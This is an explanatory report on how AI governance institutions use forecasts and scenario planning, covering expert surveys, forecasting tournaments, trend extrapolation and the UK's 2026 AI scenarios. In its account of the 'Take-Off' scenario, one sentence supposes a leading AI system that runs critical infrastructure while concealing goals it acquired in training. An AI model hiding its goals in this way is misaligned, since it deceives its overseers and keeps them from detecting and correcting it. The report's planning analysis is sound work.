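# How AI governance institutions use forecasts and scenario planning in long-horizon decisions

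## What forecasts and scenarios are, and which AI decisions need them

AI governance is the use of laws, public institutions, international agreements and AI companies' internal rules to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it consists of long-horizon decisions, whose main effects come years later or are hard to reverse. Suppose a government has to decide whether to build its own institute for testing advanced AI models. The institute would need engineers who can earn more elsewhere, a lot of computing power, and an arrangement for companies to hand over models before release. The government has to commit the money before anyone knows how fast the models will improve. A small team inside an existing regulator would be enough if progress stalls, but if it speeds up, a government without an institute will depend on what developers choose to tell it. The United Kingdom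 faced this decision in 2023 and founded what is now its AI Security Institute.

Forecasting and scenario planning are two ways to prepare for such a decision. Organisations often confuse forecasts and scenarios with each other, and with targets and plans. The table gives an example of each of the four for the testing institute, using invented figures.

| | What it is | Example | How to judge it later |
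|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A statement of how likely an event is, or what value a quantity will take, by a given date | There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2029 a model can run a month-long software project unaided | Compare it with what happened |
| Scenario | A coherent description of one possible future, which planners use to test plans and do not offer as a prediction | Progress slows after 2027, but anyone can download a capable model, and criminal groups do | Ask whether it exposed a weakness in the plan |
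| Target | A result that somebody wants | By 2029 the institute tests every leading model before release | See whether the institute met it |
| Plan | The actions and resources meant to produce the result | Hire 150 staff in three years, lease computing power, legislate for access to models | See whether people carried it out and whether it worked |

Targets are mistaken for forecasts more often than they should be. A minister who announces that an institute will test every leading model by 2029 has set a target but given no evidence that the institute will meet it. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, describes planning as a response to both forecasts and goals, in which the planner looks for actions that would make the forecast match the goal. If the forecast is that the institute will test a third of the models, the plan has to show how it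 will test the rest. The textbook adds that organisations too often set goals with no plan for reaching them and no forecast of whether they are realistic.

"Scenario" is harder to define. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) points out that scholars of the field openly admit to confusion about the term. They disagree about whether a scenario includes the decision-maker's own actions, which matters a good deal for policy. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the American research organisation RAND, includes them, defining a scenario as one guess about how the world works combined with one choice of strategy. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, leaves out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can try different policies against the same future. Leaving policy out suits the testing decision,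 because analysts can run each future once with the institute and once without it. It is also a reason not to read such scenarios as the most likely course of events, since governments will act.

Scenario planning is a group of methods that judge a plan by how it would do in several different scenarios. A single scenario is of little use, so planners need a set wide enough to include futures they dislike or doubt. A forecast can be used on its own, and it can bear more directly on a decision if it is conditional on one of the options. For example, a conditional forecast could estimate how likely the three largest developers would be to give an AI institute access to their models before release if the government created one.

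### Risk and deep uncertainty

A probability's usefulness in a decision depends on where it came from. A motor insurer with records of millions of drivers cannot tell which of them will crash next year, but it knows roughly how many will and can set its prices accordingly. This is a decision under risk, meaning that people know the probabilities or can estimate them from a good record. The usual advice in such cases is to weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best average result.

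The institute might, for example, cost £100 million and prevent £500 million of harm if AI progress is fast, but none if it is slow. Building it is then worthwhile if the probability of fast progress is above 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of £500 million is £100 million. If one adviser puts that probability at 5 per cent and another at 60, the minister should build on the second estimate but not on the first, and cannot use a record of earlier cases to settle which is right.

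Deep uncertainty exists when the people concerned cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Lempert and colleagues define it more fully as disagreement about how the main forces interact, what the probabilities are, and how to value the results. The testing decision involves all three. Researchers disagree about whether more computing power will keep producing more capable models, and about the odds. There is also disagreement, hidden by the £500 million figure, about how to weigh a rare disaster against a delay to useful products.

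An average of expert forecasts could mislead the minister. Lempert and colleagues argue that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, even when interviewed carefully. They also expect parties with a stake in the outcome to choose whatever probabilities support the policy they already favour. This second objection seems especially serious for AI, where many of the people who know most about the next models work for the companies that sell them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) goes further, arguing that under such conditions, advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

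The RAND study addressed horizons of 25 to 100 years, while a testing institute has perhaps five years to prove itself. The shorter horizon reduces uncertainty less than one might expect, because the technology changes so much in that time. The Government Office for Science treats even 2030 as a case of deep uncertainty, does not assess how likely its scenarios are, and holds that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve such uncertainty. That is too strong as a general rule, since data will settle whether a model passes a particular test next spring. Lempert and colleagues themselves allow for probabilities late in an analysis, once few uncertainties remain, provided the analysts ask how different the numbers would have to be to reverse the conclusion. In the example, the conclusion reverses when p crosses 20 per cent, and advisers who will never agree on p may still agree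 on whether it is above or below that threshold.

Experts and practised forecasters argued for months about the risk of human extinction from AI, but their estimates did not converge, according to the research group Convergence Analysis. A single decision can also involve both risk and deep uncertainty. The institute can put reasonable odds on its future rent and salaries, but the abilities of the models it will be testing in 2030 are deeply uncertain.

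### The costs of acting late and of acting early

National governments, international bodies and AI companies all have to commit themselves this way. The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* (2025) observes that departments often make decisions that affect people for decades. A decision about a public testing institute is a typical case. An international body may have to decide whether to begin negotiating common limits on models whose abilities nobody can yet describe. An AI company has to decide how much data-centre capacity to order years before it knows what customers will pay for or how much computing its future methods will need. Those orders have grown quickly. The Government Office for Science reports that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

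Waiting is risky because a response takes time to build. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, but the Act did not enter into force until August 2024, and many of its duties were to apply later still. AI can change substantially in less time than that. According to figures from the evaluation organisation METR, cited by the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These figures cover only one kind of task at partial reliability, so they do not show that models can work as independently on other tasks. Still, legislators drafting a law in March 2024 would have had a very different technology in mind. Delay also affected the British scenarios. Officials built the first set in 2023, published it in April 2025,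 and replaced it in June 2026 because so much had changed.

Waiting for better information makes sense only if it will arrive while there is still time to prepare. If an institute takes three years to become useful, and clear signs of a dangerous ability appear one year before the ability itself, a government that waits for the signs before setting up the institute will face the ability for two years without its help.

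Acting early is also risky, since the rules may fit a technology that never comes. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, which made sense for a program that screens job applications. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which have no single intended use, so legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations. Physical investment carries the same risk. After the Iran–Iraq war broke out, other oil companies stockpiled reserves while Shell sold off its excess before a glut sent prices down, according to the introduction to Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*. The stockpilers had acted promptly, but on an expectation that turned out wrong. An institute that buys equipment and hires staff for one type of model could make the same mistake, and its budget would then be hard to move.

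Acting too early and acting too late are rarely equally harmful. A government can shrink a testing team within a year or two, but a company cannot easily dismantle a data centre, and a treaty may take as long to amend as it took to agree. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for the parts of a decision that are easier to reverse.

### Where the two traditions come from

Modern scenario planning grew out of a decision much like the one about the institute. After the Second World War, the US Department of Defense had to choose which weapons to develop. The choice was hard because the weapons took years to develop and might not work, nobody knew what the political situation would be when they were ready, and their value depended on what other countries were building (Bradfield, 2012, *Scenario success criteria*). The department needed to collect the judgement of many experts and to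 try out policies in simulated futures. In the 1950s, researchers at RAND responded with the Delphi method, a structured way of polling experts, and with systems analysis, from which scenario techniques emerged.

Herman Kahn, RAND's leading strategist on civil defence, thought military planning rested on wishful thinking, and he wrote scenarios of accidental nuclear war to make the point. Because the work was secret, few outsiders knew of it until he published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. A year later he founded the Hudson Institute, where he applied the method to social questions. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which brought the word "scenario" into the planning literature. The philosopher Gaston Berger started a separate French school in the same period. He wanted images of a desirable future that could guide public policy.

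The oil company Shell turned to scenarios because its 1965 planning system looked only six years ahead, which was too short for oil projects. Studies of the year 2000 followed. Ted Newland, whose early work Harvard Business Review (2013) describes, delivered the first. Pierre Wack, then a planner at Shell's French company, tried Kahn's method on two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation. Two values for each gave four scenarios, but they helped little. Wack writes that combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. A later set, which he presented to Shell's top management, failed in the same way.

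The planners made progress when they studied what the oil-producing countries would want. They calculated that Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, which would give Iran reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. Part of what had looked uncertain was therefore already settled. Wack compares this to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which anyone can predict that the flood will reach the towns downstream within days. Shell adopted scenario planning on trial in 1971 and recommended it throughout the group in 1973, the year of the oil crisis. Its managers were reportedly prepared for the crisis itself but not for its timing. Wack had run the unit himself, and the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) cautions that people often cite a few classic corporate stories like this one as proof that the method works.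 Scenario techniques have since multiplied, and *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) reports "methodological chaos" among them.

Scored forecasting started from a different complaint, that nobody checks experts' predictions. From the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts for probabilities and compared their answers with events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that on average they failed to beat simple rules that extrapolated from the past. Such forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80 per cent to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64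 if it does not. Giving 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, so more confident forecasts improve on that only if the confidence is justified.

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a forecasting competition through its programme *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*. The programme sought better ways to draw out, weight and combine many analysts' probability judgements, including conditional forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, six teams competed between 2011 and 2015 on hundreds of geopolitical questions, and the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. IARPA (2017) highlighted several findings when it released the data, including that an average of the forecasters with the best past records did better than individual forecasters.

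The tournaments address part of the scenario planners' case against forecasting. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right. He argued that they assume tomorrow will resemble today, and so fail when conditions shift. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts had the US economy growing by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent. That forecast was a single figure. A forecaster who has to state the chance of a recession must admit that one is possible, and scores over many questions will show whether the stated chances were accurate. But the tournaments offer little practice at long-range forecasting. Their questions ran from months to about a year ahead, and a forecast about AI in 2030 cannot be scored in time to help with a decision in 2026.

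The methods can still work together. Convergence Analysis suggests using scenarios to find the questions worth forecasting. For example, a scenario might show that the testing institute achieves little if developers release capable models for anyone to download before testers have seen them. Forecasters could then estimate how likely such releases are by 2029.

### From an estimate to an action

An estimate or scenario affects AI only after a decision-maker chooses an option and a body with both the legal power and the practical means acts on it. This process can easily break down. Lempert and colleagues praised scenario techniques as an aid to strategic thinking but found that they had no formal link to the way organisations make decisions. Convergence Analysis also notes that one actor may be able to change something that another has to treat as fixed. For the institute, civil servants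 may write the scenarios and a finance ministry may settle the budget, but the models belong to private companies, some of them abroad, which may decline to hand them over.

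## How forecasts about AI are made and how accurate they have been

A minister deciding on a testing institute would probably want to know when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, will arrive. Researchers forecast this by surveying experts, running forecasting tournaments and standing panels, extending measured trends, and building models that combine several inputs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, which the human authors then checked and revised. The review found that estimated arrival dates from surveys, prediction platforms and models have all moved closer to the present, although nobody can yet check any of the methods against AGI's actual arrival.

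### Expert surveys

Survey organisers ask people who work on AI how likely a milestone is by a given year, or by which year it will reach a given probability, and usually report the median answer. In a large survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the corresponding year was 2060.

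A median that moves 13 years in one year is imprecise, and the wording of the question can move it further. When the 2023 survey asked about "full automation of labour" instead, the median was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap in one place to a difference in definition, because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. In another place they attribute it to phrasing, and both explanations may well be right. They add that different phrasings of a single definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

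Who responds also affects the results of expert surveys, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 predictions in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked. Grace and colleagues warn against treating their respondents as accurate forecasters, partly because, as Convergence Analysis notes, few answers to a question can be close to the truth when they vary widely.

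### Tournaments and panels

Tournament organisers write questions, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Participants give probabilities, often explain them, and on many platforms can revise them as news arrives. The organisers then combine the forecasts, for example by taking the median or giving more weight to people whose past forecasts were accurate, and score them once the answer is known.

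The Brier score for a yes-or-no question, (forecast − outcome)², where lower is better, rewards people for reporting what they believe. If each of many events has an 80 per cent chance of happening, someone who forecasts 80 per cent will average 0.16. Someone who exaggerates to 95 per cent scores slightly better when an event happens but scores 0.90 when it doesn't, and averages 0.18.

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. Checking this takes many resolved questions, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability. Calibration alone is also of little use. If 30 per cent of a tournament's questions resolve yes, a participant who answers 30 per cent to every question is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown which events are more likely.

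Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' forecasts, has been well calibrated across its resolved questions, but its forecasts about AI have been less accurate. Convergence Analysis cites a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, which is not much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent every time.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 in time for a decision now, so a government can at best rely on people who did well on shorter-range questions, and it is unclear whether their skill extends to longer-range ones. Where forecasters bet money, a distant deadline also ties up their stakes for years. Organisers can also ask only about things that somebody will be able to check. Sarma and colleagues think this makes AGI forecasts on forecasting platforms earlier, because passing a checkable test is usually easier than meeting the broad idea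 behind it.

### Extending measured trends

Analysts can also forecast by fitting a curve to repeated measurements and extending it. The computing power used to train leading models, for example, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. This method does not require polling experts, but analysts still have to choose the measure and the period.

The best-known measure for AI agents is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. The time needed to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target ÷ present value). Growing from 12 hours in February 2026 to a working month of 160 hours would take about 3.7 doublings. The horizon would reach that length in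 spring 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubled every four. Sarma and colleagues report signs that the trend has sped up, so the forecast depends heavily on which period is used to estimate the doubling time.

Extrapolating a trend cannot predict when a breakthrough or a plateau will end it. The scores being extrapolated may also stop measuring what they once did. MMLU, a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) covering 57 subjects, was hard in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent. GPT-4 reached 86 per cent in 2023, and later models scored too close together for the test to show much about which was better. Some of the rise may have come from exposure to the test. In one experiment, GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option 57 per cent of the time. Developers can also be too involved in the tests used to measure their models. OpenAI funded the mathematics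 benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, but the contributing mathematicians learned this only when the company announced its model's results.

### Models built from several inputs

The most influential model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, which she developed in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. It uses estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to estimate how much it would take to train a system of similar ability. It then projects when developers could afford that much computation, given hardware prices, budgets and the efficiency of training methods. Each input is a range of values with probabilities attached, so the output is a probability for each year.

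A simplified example with invented figures shows where this approach fails. Suppose training AGI takes a million times more computing power than developers now use, and the amount they use grows fourfold a year. They will reach the requirement in 10 years, or in 5 if it is a thousand times smaller and 15 if it is a thousand times larger. If the computing power they use only doubled each year, those times would become 20, 10 and 30 years. Real estimates of the brain's computation differ by as much as these requirements do, depending on what the researcher counts.

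Cotra's original median was around 2050. Analysts who have since put newer trends into models of this type get central estimates near 2030. Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023 by including AI systems that speed up AI research. Under many of his assumptions, AI goes from slightly useful research assistants to full replacements for researchers in only a few years. His result depends heavily on how much research AI can take over, which nobody knows. Sarma and colleagues point out that no independent team has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model. They value the models mainly because building them requires stating assumptions that others can dispute.

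The review treats growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift in forecasts towards earlier dates as robust signals, and any particular date as a weak one. "Robust" here means consistent across sources and reasonably independent, which is a lower standard than accuracy. The independence is doubtful, because forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives and could all be wrong in the same direction.

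### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, tested whether debate would make long-range forecasts converge. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range questions, and the others were specialists, many of them in AI, biological threats or nuclear weapons. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and debate on 172 questions. Because forecasts of human extinction by 2100 cannot be scored soon enough to reward accuracy, the institute offered bonuses for persuasive reasoning combined with accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

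The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

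Some of this may be due to the format. In comments on the announcement, participants recalled that their teammates were anonymous and that feedback took more than a week to arrive, by which time one participant had forgotten his own reasoning. Another commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The specialists were also not a representative sample. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by six orders of magnitude. It is unknown whether specialists would show a similar effect.

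By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent, which would produce Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95.

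The participants greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The choice of questions happened to favor the rules somewhat, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

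These scores did not help settle the argument about extinction. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The people most and least worried about AI had also given similar answers to many of these questions, so the answers provided little evidence about which side was right about 2100.

### The current expert panel

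A single tournament records opinion at one moment, but since 2025 the institute has run a three-year panel that answers new questions every month. The panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), compares the views of experts, such as computer scientists and economists, with those of the general public. It also includes superforecasters.

Such numbers are easy to misunderstand, as an early mistake showed. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose each of three descriptions of AI progress, and *Introducing LEAP* first presented the average answers as probabilities. The institute corrected this after readers objected. A panellist may be certain that a quarter of her colleagues will choose "rapid" progress in 2030, yet believe that they will be mistaken and that rapid progress has almost no chance of happening.

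Several of the panel's forecasts have already proved too low or soon looked too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and to reach 33 per cent only by the end of 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, and concludes that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a comment on the post, earlier models had together already solved three, though no single model had solved more than one.

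The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists forecast the longest software task, on METR's measure, that any model would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

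The same panellists also forecast when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. But going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so even at the older seven-month pace, models would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and many had probably answered before the Mythos result came out. Still, trend extrapolation did well on the 2022 questions, so a government using the panel's date should ask what would slow the trend.

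AI forecasts can err in either direction. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reviewed a forecasting survey for 2025 and found that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Shifting every AI forecast a few years earlier would therefore be a poor correction, especially for questions about the economy or public opinion.

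### How far apart present forecasts lie

The forecasts below all concern very advanced AI. The panel's figures come from its spring 2026 survey, and Sarma and colleagues report the others.

| Who made the forecast, and when | What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, January 2026 | Models perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | Within one to two years |
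| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, late 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own test, which is easier than many definitions | About 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, by the panel's definition | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
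| Experts on the same panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Under the panel's definition, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available, which excludes systems used only inside a company's laboratory, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

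The condition "if it happens before 2100" is easy to overlook. The median expert gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by then and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the overall chance would reach 50 per cent in the later 2050s. This is rough arithmetic on medians, but it is closer to what the experts said than the headline "AGI by 2050". AGI could also arrive earlier, since their conditional forecast puts a quarter of the probability before 2040.

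Definitions account for a large part of the spread. In one survey, the forecast for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the forecast for machines that outperform people at every task. Some people forecast the first appearance of an ability, others its wide use, and others its effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Definitions must also explain part of the 17-year gap between Metaculus and the panel's experts, but it is impossible to tell how much from these figures because different people answered different questions.

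Experts often disagree widely even when they answer the same question. When the institute asked experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040, a quarter of them gave at least 81 per cent and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. Sarma and colleagues trace disputes like this to disagreement about whether larger versions of present systems will be enough, how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research, and how quickly businesses will adopt it. The first two questions matter most for the testing institute, since a dangerous ability can do harm before most businesses have adopted AI.

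### AI systems that forecast

AI systems now make forecasts too. The newer ones are language models that read the news, look up data and give a probability with reasons. Some developers have several models investigate parts of a question and debate the answer.

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the humans led by 20 points per question on its scoring scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten humans still beat every bot. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and all 274 together trailed the humans by 12 points. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in September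 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity means the two are statistically indistinguishable, which does not show that they are equally good. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that such systems could not compete with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that few of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that those tend to have the shortest horizons. The company grew out of Tetlock's project and sells human forecasts, so it has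 an interest in the objection, but the point about horizons is sound.

Earlier claims of parity deserve less trust because many rested on backtesting, in which researchers ask a model about past events while trying to withhold the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that information about the outcome often reaches the model anyway. The Metaculus comparisons avoid this by using questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

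Policy questions are mostly conditional, and AI systems have a weaker record on these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post that draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not show a minister whether a policy would cause the outcome. For example, AI companies might be very likely to share their models if a government founds a testing institute, but only because governments tend to found one after the companies have agreed to cooperate. The forecast would then be accurate even though the institute had no effect on the companies' decision.

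## How a set of AI scenarios is built

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. A scenario planner can work without settling that disagreement by writing one scenario for each date that would change the decision. According to Convergence Analysis, the economist Anton Korinek wrote three: AGI in about five years, AGI in about 20 years, and business as usual. Anthropic also built three scenarios, but varied the difficulty of making advanced AI safe instead of the arrival date. With so few scenarios, a planner can reason through each one without special tools.

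Planners often combine two factors because a single factor leaves a lot out. AGI in five years, for example, would pose different problems for a testing institute depending on whether three companies kept their models private or anyone could download them.

### Two factors in a grid

Scenario writers start by looking for critical uncertainties, factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. They choose two, take the two extremes of each, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. The earlier example of the testing institute depended only on the speed of progress. The grid below adds a second uncertainty, whether developers release their best models for anyone to download.

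| Harm the institute prevents | Developers keep their best models private | Anyone can download the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is slow | None | None |
| Progress is fast | £500 million | None, because the models spread before testers have seen them |

The institute fails when progress is fast and the models are open. A planner who assumed private models and varied only the speed would miss this and conclude that fast progress justifies the institute. Varying only the openness while assuming slow progress would also hide the failure, because openness would appear to make no difference.

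The Government Office for Science advises choosing factors that are independent of each other. If developers always stopped releasing models once the models became dangerous, the bottom right cell would describe a future that could hardly happen. Planners can also use more than two values for each factor. Combining Korinek's three dates with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty would make nine scenarios. The choice of factors probably matters more than the number of values, as Wack's disappointing early grid for Shell showed.

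### Finding the factors

The Government Office for Science offers officials 12 tools in its *Futures Toolkit*, and several of them supply material for scenarios. One is horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. A team scanning for the testing institute might read technical papers, export rules and company announcements, and note anything that could matter in five years, even if it looks minor today.

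Expert elicitation is a way to find out what specialists believe. The toolkit includes a version of the Delphi method, which collects opinions anonymously to look for consensus and measure how far views differ. The Food Standards Agency used it to ask how Britain's food system might change over ten years, and the answers helped set its research priorities. Disagreement is often more useful than consensus for building scenarios. A factor that experts disagree on could become an axis, while one they agree on can go into every scenario, although experts can also agree and be wrong.

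Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works back to the present. If the institute is to test every leading model by 2029, it may need agreements with developers by 2028 and a law supporting those agreements by 2027. Officials then separate the steps that the UK controls from those it can only influence. In the British guidance, backcasting comes after the scenarios are written, because officials use the scenarios to decide which future they want. Backcasting produces a sequence of actions but doesn't show what happens if events go against the plan, so officials still need to test the plan against futures they don't want.

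### The British scenarios of 2023 and 2026

To handle more than two factors, planners can use morphological analysis, which lists every combination of the factors' values and removes the inconsistent ones. The Government Office for Science used this method in 2023 to build the first British set of scenarios, along with workshops involving more than 70 experts. Officials chose five critical uncertainties: the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, its adoption, and geopolitics. They described two plausible extremes for each in 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

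They then compared each extreme with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Comparing pairs of values saves effort because each pair the officials reject rules out eight of the 32 possible combinations, one for each way the other three factors can combine. Five factors with two values each produce 40 such pairs to judge. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The team wrote these up as full narratives.

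The experts voted for variety and usefulness, so a scenario's selection is not evidence of how likely it is. The consistency checks also relied on judgement. One of the 2023 scenarios, *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, combined widespread job losses with only middling AI adoption. In the new edition, officials raised adoption to the maximum because they reasoned that many firms would have to adopt AI before so many people lost their jobs.

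The June 2026 edition keeps the method and most of the factors but uses entirely new evidence. Officials separated job losses from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without dismissing people. This gave them six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. Of the 15,625 possible combinations, they used research and expert judgement to choose five to write up.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
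|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores cover the range that the officials found plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and a 5 for security still allows some criminal use. A high score is good in some columns and bad in others. The scores are rough. Slow Burn, for example, gets a 3 for distribution in its own chapter and a 2 in an annex.

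In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, a market fall pushes developers towards selling what they already have, and defences generally keep pace with attacks. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, almost catch up with private ones. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, and attackers mostly outpace defenders.

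In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030. People are still involved in most decisions, unemployment is stable, and allied governments have agreed on safety standards because of earlier accidents. AI is equally capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market. Only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find other work, and much of the profit leaves the UK. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029. The United States and China are racing each other, and the leading system runs critical infrastructure while concealing goals it picked up in training.

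In two pairs of scenarios, both members have the same capability score, so an official can see how much the outcome depends on other factors. When capability is scored at 1, the difference between a quiet decade and frequent serious cyberattacks comes largely from who can obtain the models and how well defenders keep up.

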